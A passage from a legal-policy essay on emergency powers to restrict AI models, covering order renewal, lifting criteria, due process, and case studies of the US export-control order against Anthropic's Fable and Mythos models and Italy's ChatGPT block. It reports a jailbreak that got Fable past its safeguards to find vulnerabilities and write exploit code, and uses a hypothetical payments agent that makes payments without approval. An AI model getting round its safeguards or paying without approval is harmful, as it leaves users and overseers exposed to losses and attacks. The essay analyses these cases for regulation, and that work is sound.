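These examples probably exaggerate how automatic renewal is, because they involve powers that an administration wanted to keep for reasons beyond the original emergency. Before the first Campbell order, President Trump had already made it official policy to keep coal plants open. An official with no such policy may be glad to let an order lapse, but a law on AI has to work under both kinds of official.

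Making each renewal harder to obtain than the last would be safer than setting a strict limit on the number of renewals. A strict limit would prevent endless orders, but a real danger might outlast it, which would be a worse problem. The secretary could decide on the first renewal, but a judge would have to approve any later ones. The secretary would also have to report what investigators had learned since the previous decision and explain why a narrower order would no longer be enough. The German constitutional court took a similar view of long-lasting pandemic restrictions.

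### When an order ends too soon

An order can also lapse before a repair exists. Suppose on day 45 of the payments case the investigators still cannot tell whether the agent or the log is at fault, and the secretary has no written finding ready. The provisional order ends that day, and the company, which had refused to disable payments, may switch them back on.

If a provisional order expires under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary might be unable to act again, because a final order requires a provisional order that is still in effect, and a new provisional order requires materially different facts. This could happen even if a renewal is only one day late, so a staff shortage or a clerical error could end the restriction on a dangerous model.

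An order that prevents an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, needs more protection against an accidental lapse than one that suspends a hosted function. A lapse of one hour would give the developer enough time to publish the weights. A short lapse in the suspension of a hosted function may do limited damage, because the provider can stop the function again.

One remedy is to allow a single extension of up to five days if the secretary explains in writing why the decision is late. Another is to let the heavier restriction lapse first. In the payments case, a shutdown could end on day 45 while banks would still have to confirm each payment for two more weeks. The businesses would get most of their service back, and an overlooked fault could do much less damage.

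### Choosing the period

The end date should fall when officials can expect to know enough to make a better decision, even if the repair will take longer. In the payments case, calling the twelve businesses and comparing the agent's logs with outside records might take a day, and the official needs a few hours to read the results, so two days is a reasonable first period.

If the investigators confirm the fault, the length of the renewal should depend on the repair. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o. With another day for tests, two for a gradual return to service and one for delays, the renewal should last five days. If engineers have to retrain the model, the work might take two months, but the official could still set the next end date two weeks later and check then whether the earlier version has become safe to use.

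The right period also depends on how burdensome the measure is. The table uses the earlier figures for the higher rate of harm, $1 billion a day, with a 20 percent chance that the fault is real. It compares two mistakes. In the first, the order lapses two days before investigators have an answer, and the company restarts everything. In the second, investigators find on day 2 that the alarm was false, but nobody lifts the order until day 45. The second row allows for the 80 percent chance that the alarm is false.

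| Expected loss from the mistake | Payments disabled | Agent shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Order ends two days too early | $278 million | $356 million |
| Order stays 43 days after a false alarm is exposed | $34 million | $688 million |

Ending the payment block too early is a larger mistake than ending it too late, so the official can set a later end date. At the lower rate of harm, however, letting the block lapse two days too early would cost only about $26 million, slightly less than leaving it in place for 43 needless days. Leaving the shutdown in place too long is worse than ending it too early, so the official should set an early end date, even if that may mean renewing the shutdown.

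A statutory maximum has to be long enough for difficult cases, and 45 days may be reasonable for a dangerous model that takes weeks to test. But the energy orders show how easily the maximum becomes the usual period. A law could require officials to explain in each order why a shorter period would not be enough.

### Lifting criteria for the unapproved payments

In the invented order, the official commits to lifting it if people did approve the payments, or if a repaired or earlier version "reliably waits for approval". The company and the official could argue for days about what "reliably" means, so the order should specify what evidence will count.

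A run of clean tests gives a rough answer. If an agent fails at a rate q, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 tests, so if it passes them all, its true failure rate is probably below 1 percent. Supporting a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Even that rate may be too risky, because an agent that makes 5,000 large payments a day would make about five of them without approval. The agent may also behave differently with simulated accounts than with real ones, so the official should restore payments in stages.

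The following criteria, also invented, could replace the last clause of the order. They assume a law that allows short renewals.

1. **False alarm.** The official will lift the whole order if the businesses can show who approved every payment in the twelve complaints and in a random sample of 300 other payments with no recorded approval.
2. **Earlier version.** The version from before Sunday may return if it waits for approval in 3,000 simulated payments above $10,000 without a single failure.
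3. **Repaired version.** A repaired version must pass the same test. The company must explain what caused the fault, and engineers who did not work on the repair must try to make the agent pay by another route and fail.
4. **Return in stages.** An earlier or repaired version may first make payments for 400 businesses for one day. The company must check every large payment with those businesses that day. If they approved all of them, the official will lift the order for everyone else.
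5. **Time to answer.** The official will answer within 12 hours of receiving the evidence and give reasons for any refusal. If no answer arrives, the trial with 400 businesses may begin.
6. **Renewal.** To continue the order after Wednesday, the official must state in writing what remains unknown, what investigators have done since Monday and when they expect an answer. The renewal ends on that date or after seven days, whichever is earlier. A judge must approve any further renewal.

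The first criterion is strict because even one payment that nobody can explain is a good reason to keep investigating before every business gets automatic payments back, though it does not prove that the agent is at fault.

The trial limits the damage if the tests have missed something. If the 400 businesses are typical, they account for 1 percent of the payments, or about 50 large ones a day, which the company can easily check. The block stays in force for the other 39,600 businesses, so the official does not have to issue a new order if the trial fails. Because the trial is small, it is also acceptable to begin it when the official misses the deadline. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the official's silence should not count as permission, because one failure could be a disaster.

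Investigators may find other problems while they work, such as the agent storing invoices without encrypting them. That may justify a separate order or an ordinary investigation, but it is no reason to keep blocking payments once the agent has met the criteria for resuming them.

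## Giving the affected company a hearing and a court

The company that receives the payments order at 10 a.m. on Monday has to block the payments by 10:15, even if it is convinced that only its approval log is broken. American and European law both let officials act in an emergency before hearing the company's side, provided that it gets a fair chance to object soon afterward.

### Why the hearing can come second

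The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking anyone's property without "due process of law". This normally requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government acts, but the Supreme Court has long made an exception for urgent dangers. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it held that a city could seize and destroy rotten food without first hearing the owner, who could sue for damages later.

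*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to a case about an order against an AI system. A federal law required inspectors to stop a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. Much like workplace law, it defined that danger as a condition likely to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could correct it. The Court upheld the power because inspectors needed to act quickly, the definition limited what they could do, and a mine operator who asked for temporary relief had to get an answer within five days.

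A hearing held after a suspension begins can come too late to be constitutional. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing but objected that the trainer could serve the full 15 days before anyone decided whether he deserved the penalty.

How long a company can be made to wait for a hearing and decision depends on the case. After a grand jury charged a bank president with a felony, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation suspended him, and the law allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court found this acceptable. It considered how much the delay would hurt him, why the government needed the delay, and how likely it was that the suspension was a mistake. The indictment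 counted heavily because a body independent of the regulator had already found probable cause, which the Court said gave "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted".

An order against an AI model will seldom follow anything like an indictment. The nearest equivalent is a referral from one of the outside verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would license, since a verifier has seen the developer's records and does not work for the secretary of commerce. Without a referral, a mistake is more likely. A shutdown can also hurt thousands of businesses, while the order in *Mallen* applied to one banker. Congress should therefore not treat the 90 days in that case as a safe limit.

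### Two routes to court

The two House bills of July 2026 offer very different protection.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | No notice or hearing required | Notice and a chance to object and fix the problem, unless there is no time |
| Deadline for objecting | 48 hours | 10 days |
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
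| Time for a decision | 5 days, after which silence counts as refusal | 30 days, including a hearing |
| Evidence the company may see | No rule | Everything the secretary relied on |
| Burden of proof | No rule | On the secretary |
| Does an objection suspend the order? | No | No |
| Court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |

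Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the Kill Switch Act, a company might have to write its objection without knowing what evidence the secretary has. The surface mining law also set a five-day limit, but it required the official to answer. Under the bill, the secretary can refuse by doing nothing, which leaves the company with no stated reasons to challenge. The bill does require notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the secretary fines a company for disobeying an order, but the order itself may cost the company far more than the fine.

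The Kill Switch Act's main advantage is early access to a court. The company may petition the D.C. Circuit on the day it receives the order, and nothing in the bill stops the judges from suspending the order while they consider the case. If the company also asks the secretary to reconsider, the court may wait up to five days for the secretary's answer.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act provides a much better hearing. The secretary must give the company all the information behind the order, with no exception for classified material, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief that something happened, which is well short of proof. If judges adopted that meaning, the secretary's burden would be lighter than the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan suggests,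 since the summary refers to "justifying the order".

But the secretary who issued the order also rules on it, after a hearing conducted by the secretary or a hearing officer the secretary picks. An independent judge normally reviews the case only after a final order. Even if the company in the payments case asks for a hearing on the first day, the provisional order can last until day 37. By then, on the invented figures used earlier, a shutdown would have cost the businesses $740 million, and a payment block $37 million. Once the company sues, the court has 10 days to set a schedule but no deadline for a ruling.

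Some provisional orders might never reach a judge. The bill bars ordinary review until the secretary issues a final order, so if the secretary lets a provisional order lapse without replacing it, that review never becomes available. A secretary with a weak case could stop a model for up to 45 days this way.

The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency section itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. It is less clear whether a company could use this exception to argue that a particular order violated its rights. Judges would probably allow it, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must say so very clearly if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. The revised FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues compare with its rivals, may change these rules.

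### Would a judge look for a gentler measure?

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the court may set aside a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The wording comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The Kill Switch Act sets no standard of review, so the same one would probably apply by default.

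*The Limits of Deference* (McPherson, 2026) explains that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Judges generally look only at the material the agency had when it decided. They ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and whether it made a clear error of judgment.

Under this standard, a court can fault an agency for ignoring an alternative. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), regulators had dropped a rule requiring either airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, mainly because drivers could easily detach the belts. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary because the regulators had not considered requiring airbags alone, though it added that an agency need not consider every conceivable option.

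A written order that shuts down the payment agent without mentioning the payment tool would be open to the same objection. But if the secretary writes that the agent might also pay through a bank's website, and has some evidence for this, a judge will probably accept the shutdown. This check is weaker than the necessity test, because the judge would mostly ask whether the secretary had a sensible reason to reject a milder measure, not whether that measure would have worked about as well.

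The company can improve its chances by proposing the milder measure in writing, with test results from its engineers, before the secretary makes the final decision. The proposal then becomes part of the record, so the secretary cannot easily ignore it.

The FRONTIER Act's duty to lift unnecessary parts of an order would help more. Refusing to lift a restriction on safe payments, such as those a bank has confirmed, would be contrary to law, however well the secretary explained the decision. Judges would still defer to the secretary on technical facts, such as whether the agent could fake a confirmation. An express duty to choose the least restrictive measure would let companies make the same kind of argument against the original order.

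### What operators can demand in Europe

Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the operator how to challenge it and by when. Before acting, the authority must give the operator at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the operator as soon as possible afterward and promptly review the measure. Article 79 of the AI Act applies these rules to orders against AI systems, and Article 94 extends the same rights to providers of general-purpose models.

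European judges also accept that a hearing can come after the measure. Binder and colleagues cite *Dokter* (2006), in which Dutch authorities acted against foot-and-mouth disease without first hearing the farmers. The European Court of Justice found this acceptable because the farmers could contest the measures afterward. But when officials skip the hearing, their duty to give reasons becomes more important, because an affected person may have nothing else on which to base a challenge.

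Legislation varies widely in how much protection it offers by itself. Of the eight EU emergency powers that Binder and colleagues compared in 2018, only the three in financial regulation explicitly required officials to hear the affected firm beforehand. The same three required written reasons, repeated review and publication, and allowed an appeal to a special board and then to the EU's courts. The emergency power over food listed no safeguards. General principles of EU law fill some of these gaps, but Binder and colleagues want legislators to write the safeguards into the legislation. Article 18 puts the AI Act closer to the financial rules than to the food rules.

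A right to go to court does not guarantee that the court will examine the measure closely. In *Affish* (1997), an importer challenged a ban on fish products from Japan, imposed after EU experts found poor hygiene at some Japanese plants. Nobody had inspected the plant that supplied the importer. The court still upheld the total ban, because inspecting every plant was impractical and public health required speed. An AI provider with a well-run model could lose in the same way if officials generalized from its competitors' failures.

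It is also hard to get an EU measure suspended while a case is pending. The applicant must have a plausible case, face serious and irreparable damage, and have interests that outweigh the public's. EU judges do not normally count financial loss as irreparable. A company losing $20 million a day under a mistaken order might therefore remain bound by it until the final judgment, unless it could show another kind of damage.

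### When the stated reason is not the real one

An official might use an emergency power to punish a company for criticizing the government, or to help a competitor, and give a different reason in the order to conceal the real one. An order that rests on such a pretext is arbitrary and capricious.

Proving that the government's stated reason is a pretext is difficult. According to McPherson, judges look beyond the official record only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Evidence can include an unexplained break with past practice, contradictions in the record, or officials' own public statements. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the commerce secretary.

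Judges are even more cautious when national security is involved. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court majority upheld limits on travel from certain countries because there was some evidence of a genuine security concern, despite the president's statements about Muslims. But the Court had warned in an earlier case that national security must not become a "talisman" against inconvenient claims.

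Recent challenges to orders halting offshore wind construction suggest that this deference has limits. In December 2025 the Interior Department halted five projects for "reasons of national security". McPherson reports that the developers complained that the explanations were vague and relied on classified information, and pointed to President Trump's open dislike of wind power. Judges issued preliminary injunctions for all five projects, allowing work to continue during the litigation. Revolution Wind, one of the five, had already won an injunction against an August stop-work order.

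An AI developer in the same position could not get such an injunction against a provisional order under the July FRONTIER Act, except on constitutional grounds. The developer would also have a harder time proving pretext. The act defines an imminent risk so broadly that a secretary could truthfully find one in many powerful models and then act only against a company the administration disliked. Congress could make such selective enforcement harder by requiring the secretary to state in each order whether comparable models pose the same danger and, if so, why the order does not cover them.

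The bill contains several defenses against misuse. If the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the secretary must apply them before making a final finding, which would make special treatment easier to spot. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish any. Congress must receive a copy of each order, a notice within seven days of the order's end explaining how it ended, and a report twice a year on every order, hearing and lawsuit. These submissions must be unclassified as far as practicable.

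The public would learn less. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with a reason for any redaction. A provisional order would therefore become public if the secretary lifted it early, but might never become public if it lapsed. The Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for its report to Congress and requires no publication.

The FRONTIER Act's rule that officials may use no other procedure also protects against misuse, because a restriction that skips the required steps is unenforceable and the developer may sue. But the rule covers only restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who instead cites foreign espionage under an export law could claim that the rule does not apply. The developer would then have to prove that espionage was a pretext and that the real ground was catastrophic risk.

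### Customers have no seat at the hearing

Under both bills, only the company that receives an order may ask the secretary to reconsider it, hold a hearing or lift it. A hospital that relies on the company's model has no such right, and the Constitution probably does not give it one. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government had withdrawn a nursing home's certification, which threatened to force its elderly residents to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the decision was directed at the home and affected them only indirectly.

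The July FRONTIER Act does not limit suits over a final order to developers, so the hospital might be able to sue at that stage if it could show that the order injured it. In the EU, people other than the addressee must usually show that a decision concerns them directly and individually, which is difficult for one customer among thousands. A company that asks for a suspension also usually cannot rely on its customers' losses to prove urgency, though judges may consider those losses when they balance the interests.

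Even customers who could sue often would not. In the payments case, a shutdown costs the 40,000 businesses $20 million a day in total, but each loses only $500 a day on average, far less than a lawsuit in Washington would cost. They therefore depend on the company to make their case. It may do so poorly if it wants to stay on good terms with the regulator, or if it would rather accept a broad order than reveal an embarrassing fault.

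They also have little prospect of compensation if the alarm is false. A private party that obtains an emergency court order must normally post a bond to cover the other side's losses, but Rule 65 exempts the federal government. Neither bill compensates anyone for a mistaken order. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the European Court of Justice found that British fish farmers had no right to compensation for stocks destroyed to contain a disease. But those fish were diseased or at risk of disease, whereas many businesses in a mistaken shutdown would lose a service that was working properly.

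Letting customers apply directly to the official for an exemption would be more practical than giving each one a hearing, which would defeat the purpose of an emergency order. The official would answer within hours if lives may depend on the service. A hospital that relies on the service could then reach the official before its first night shift without it, and judges would have the hospital's account in the record.

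### Is a model's output speech?

If restricting a model restricts protected speech, the First Amendment might require the government to use the least restrictive means, a requirement neither bill expressly includes. Courts have not settled whether such a restriction does restrict protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

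A developer can argue that its model produces words, that its training decisions shape those words as an editor shapes a newspaper, and that users have a right to receive them. The government can reply that nobody at the company chose a particular answer or even knew of it. There is a similar argument over published weights. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and hardly anyone reads a file of weights.

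Whether an order raises a serious free-speech problem may depend more on the order than on the model. Sending money is an act, so a ban on an AI agent's unapproved payments should not raise one. Shutting down the agent completely because of those payments might not either. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, although the closure also stopped book sales. An order forbidding a chatbot to discuss a particular subject would be much easier to challenge because it singles out content.

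A free-speech claim could also undermine the FRONTIER Act's delay before court review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system in which a state board could ban a film before its release. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must decide promptly. If judges applied the same rule to the suspension of a chatbot, 37 or 45 days without ordinary review would be very hard to defend. Officials can reduce this risk by restricting what a system can do, such as make payments or access other computers, instead of which topics it can discuss.

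### How soon a judge should step in

In the invented payments case, suppose a judge's approval takes two hours and the chance of a real fault is 20 percent. If the harm is $1 billion a day, waiting for approval before a shutdown adds about $15 million to the expected loss. At $100 million a day, waiting adds nothing, because the shutdown's expected benefit is no larger than its cost. Officials could therefore wait for a judge when the harm is slow or the proposed measure is very burdensome, but not when money is leaving the accounts at $1 billion a day.

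A court review soon after the order, unlike one before it, takes place while the restriction is already protecting people. If a judge recognizes a false alarm and ends a shutdown on day 3 instead of day 37, the businesses save $680 million.

Such early review is open to reasonable objections. Judges know less about AI than the secretary's technical staff, and both sides may still lack reliable evidence on the third day. The company's engineers would have to prepare for court when they should be looking for the fault. A developer might also persuade a judge to lift an order just before the danger became clear.

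These are reasons to keep the early review narrow. The order could take effect at once, and the company could ask for a ruling within 72 hours on whether there was credible evidence of danger and whether the secretary had considered the obvious milder measures. The full hearing would follow once investigators knew more. If the order stops a developer from publishing a model's weights, it should stay in force until the judge has ruled and the government has had time to appeal, because the developer could publish them within minutes of winning.

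## How real interventions measure up

Congress has not passed any of the proposed emergency powers, so officials who wanted to stop an AI system have had to use older laws on exports, privacy, the internet or cars. To judge what they did, it helps to ask what the danger was, how good the evidence was, which less restrictive measures were available, what the chosen measure covered, how long it lasted and what ended it.

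### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the best human experts. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was open to the public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

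Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it first and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterward. Jassy also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

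The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to repair the model on Friday, 12 June. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

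The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable had been out for only three days, so few customers had probably come to depend on it.

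Mythos was harder to replace because its users were defending computer systems and no other model was as good. Nobody has published an estimate of what either group lost.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which described a copy seen by Bloomberg.

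The letter relied on two provisions. The first is a regulation on exports that could serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second provision before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

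Both provisions require an export. Export law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

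The government could make two arguments in reply. The first is that a foreign laboratory could ask a model a huge number of questions and train an imitation on the answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The second is that the answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who discusses the second argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but doubted that it supported a ban on all foreign access unless Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

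A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the legal question may stay open until an official uses the power again.

### Four explanations for one order

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each implies a different way of ending it.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Sacks blamed the jailbreak. An unnamed official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Two days later a senior official pointed to Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

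A better classifier would deal with the jailbreak but not with weak government computers, and strengthening those computers would not keep the model away from Chinese intelligence. Anthropic therefore could not tell from the public explanations what it had to do to get its models back.

The public evidence concerns the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. If these results are right, the order failed the suitability test for this technique, because an attacker could have used another model.

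Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders supported its position. By 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government could also have easily checked the central claim by giving GPT-5.5 the same code to read.

There is still a case for the government's caution. Safeguards were the main barrier between the public and a model with Mythos's abilities, and a small hole in them suggested there could be larger ones. Anthropic had said that somebody would probably one day find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials could worry about the next technique without believing that the Amazon technique was dangerous in itself.

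Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. But the company also described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which sounds easy to discover. Such a jailbreak could spread quickly while doing little harm, which would justify a quick repair more clearly than a worldwide shutdown.

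### What a narrower order could have covered

The government should probably have decided on Mythos separately, because a way around Fable's safeguards reveals little about a model that has fewer safeguards and is available only to trusted partners. Keeping Mythos from foreign intelligence services would have required checking who those partners were, and two weeks later the government approved access on that basis.

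For Fable, the company could have sent every request involving software security to an older model for a few days while officials studied the jailbreak. It already had classifiers that recognized most such requests, and blocked requests now go to Claude Opus 4.8 in much the same way. Rerouting these requests would have left writing, research and most other uses unaffected. It might not have stopped a jailbreak that disguised its purpose from the classifiers, so officials would have had to test the measure first.

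Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address either danger. If the concern was criminals using the jailbreak, American criminals could use it too. If the concern was foreign military intelligence, the order was too broad, because it also applied to people like a nurse in Canada, while the regulation behind it was aimed at a short list of countries. Blocking those countries would have been closer to the stated purpose, though users there could disguise their location.

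The ban on foreign employees may even have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The best argument for starting with the broad measure is the need to act quickly, since a successful attack on a bank or hospital might do irreversible damage. Shutting Fable down for two days while officials tested the jailbreak on other models would have been easy to defend. But the order applied "until further notice", with no stated conditions for lifting it.

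### How the controls ended

The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos, including their foreign employees, and gave Anthropic's foreign employees access too. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but kept the restrictions on Fable. It also notes that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

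In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users still bear some burden now that the order has ended, but a much lighter one than losing the model.

Lutnick's conditions went well beyond this repair. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Such conditions may be sensible policy, but a promise about future models does not make the current one safer, and a company will agree to many things to get its best product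 back online.

Anthropic presents its commitments under the arrangement as an extension of previous cooperation. It promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, a chance to test those models' safeguards, and computing power for joint research. It also said the rules should be written into law and apply equally to all frontier developers.

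### What the government has not disclosed

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced rival bills on emergency powers five weeks later. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) shows that the four asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, and asked whether other models had the same capability and what criteria would end the restrictions.

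Most of these questions remain unanswered in the public record. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its "evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said another part of the Commerce Department did such assessments, but he did not describe the results. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

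The secrecy makes it hard to rule out a political motive. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. None of this proves a pretext, and the quick restoration counts somewhat against one, since an administration that wanted to punish the company could have kept the controls in place longer.

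The episode also changed how other companies release models. A June executive order had set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that path. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

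Adam Conner's October analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026), describes the result as licensing in practice. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether a participating company could still share its models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials had finished the framework in early August.

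An emergency order that lasted 18 days thus helped create a standing restriction with no known limits. Charlie Bullock, a researcher on AI law, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that acting this way is a serious problem even if the order was justified. He calls the response heavy-handed and ad hoc, and says it gave the company no due process. On the available evidence, a short pause was reasonable, but the case for this order was weak.

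### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's privacy authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante used its ordinary powers under Article 58 of the GDPR. It did not need the urgent procedure in Article 66 because OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so no other country's authority was in charge of the case.

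Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and produced false statements about real people. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but the company did not check users' ages.

The evidence for most of this was good, since anyone could see that ChatGPT had no age check. The urgency is less clear, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug and ChatGPT had been public for four months. Each further day might bring more unlawful processing, but a correction order with a deadline could have dealt with much of that.

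The restriction also addressed some of these problems better than others. OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy, which kept Italian children off the service and stopped new conversations from Italy from reaching its servers. But the block did not remove Italians' data from a model OpenAI had already trained, or prevent a user in France from getting a false answer about someone in Rome.

On 11 April the Garante gave OpenAI a list of requirements, most of them due by the end of the month. The company had to explain its use of data, stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and let both users and non-users object to the use of their data. It also had to ask users their age. It had until 30 September to start verifying those ages, provided it submitted a plan by 31 May. OpenAI made enough of these changes to restore the service on 28 April, about four weeks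 after the block began.

These conditions for lifting the block were much better than the ones Anthropic received. They were public and specific, set dates, and let the service return before the slowest repair was complete. But the Garante could have issued the same list on 30 March and kept the block in reserve. It might have argued that OpenAI would have moved more slowly with its service still running, and the speed of the changes gives that argument some support.

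The Garante kept investigating after it let ChatGPT return, and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The full finding took almost 21 months, which was far too long to keep a block in place.

### What the Italian block did to programmers

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they collected hourly data on the work of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Some were in Italy and the rest were in other European countries where ChatGPT still worked.

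The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italians' output after the block with the change elsewhere over the same days. This removes any drop that both groups share, such as one caused by a holiday. The remaining difference estimates the block's effect, as long as output in both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. The loss was about one working day per programmer, out of about 18 during the block.

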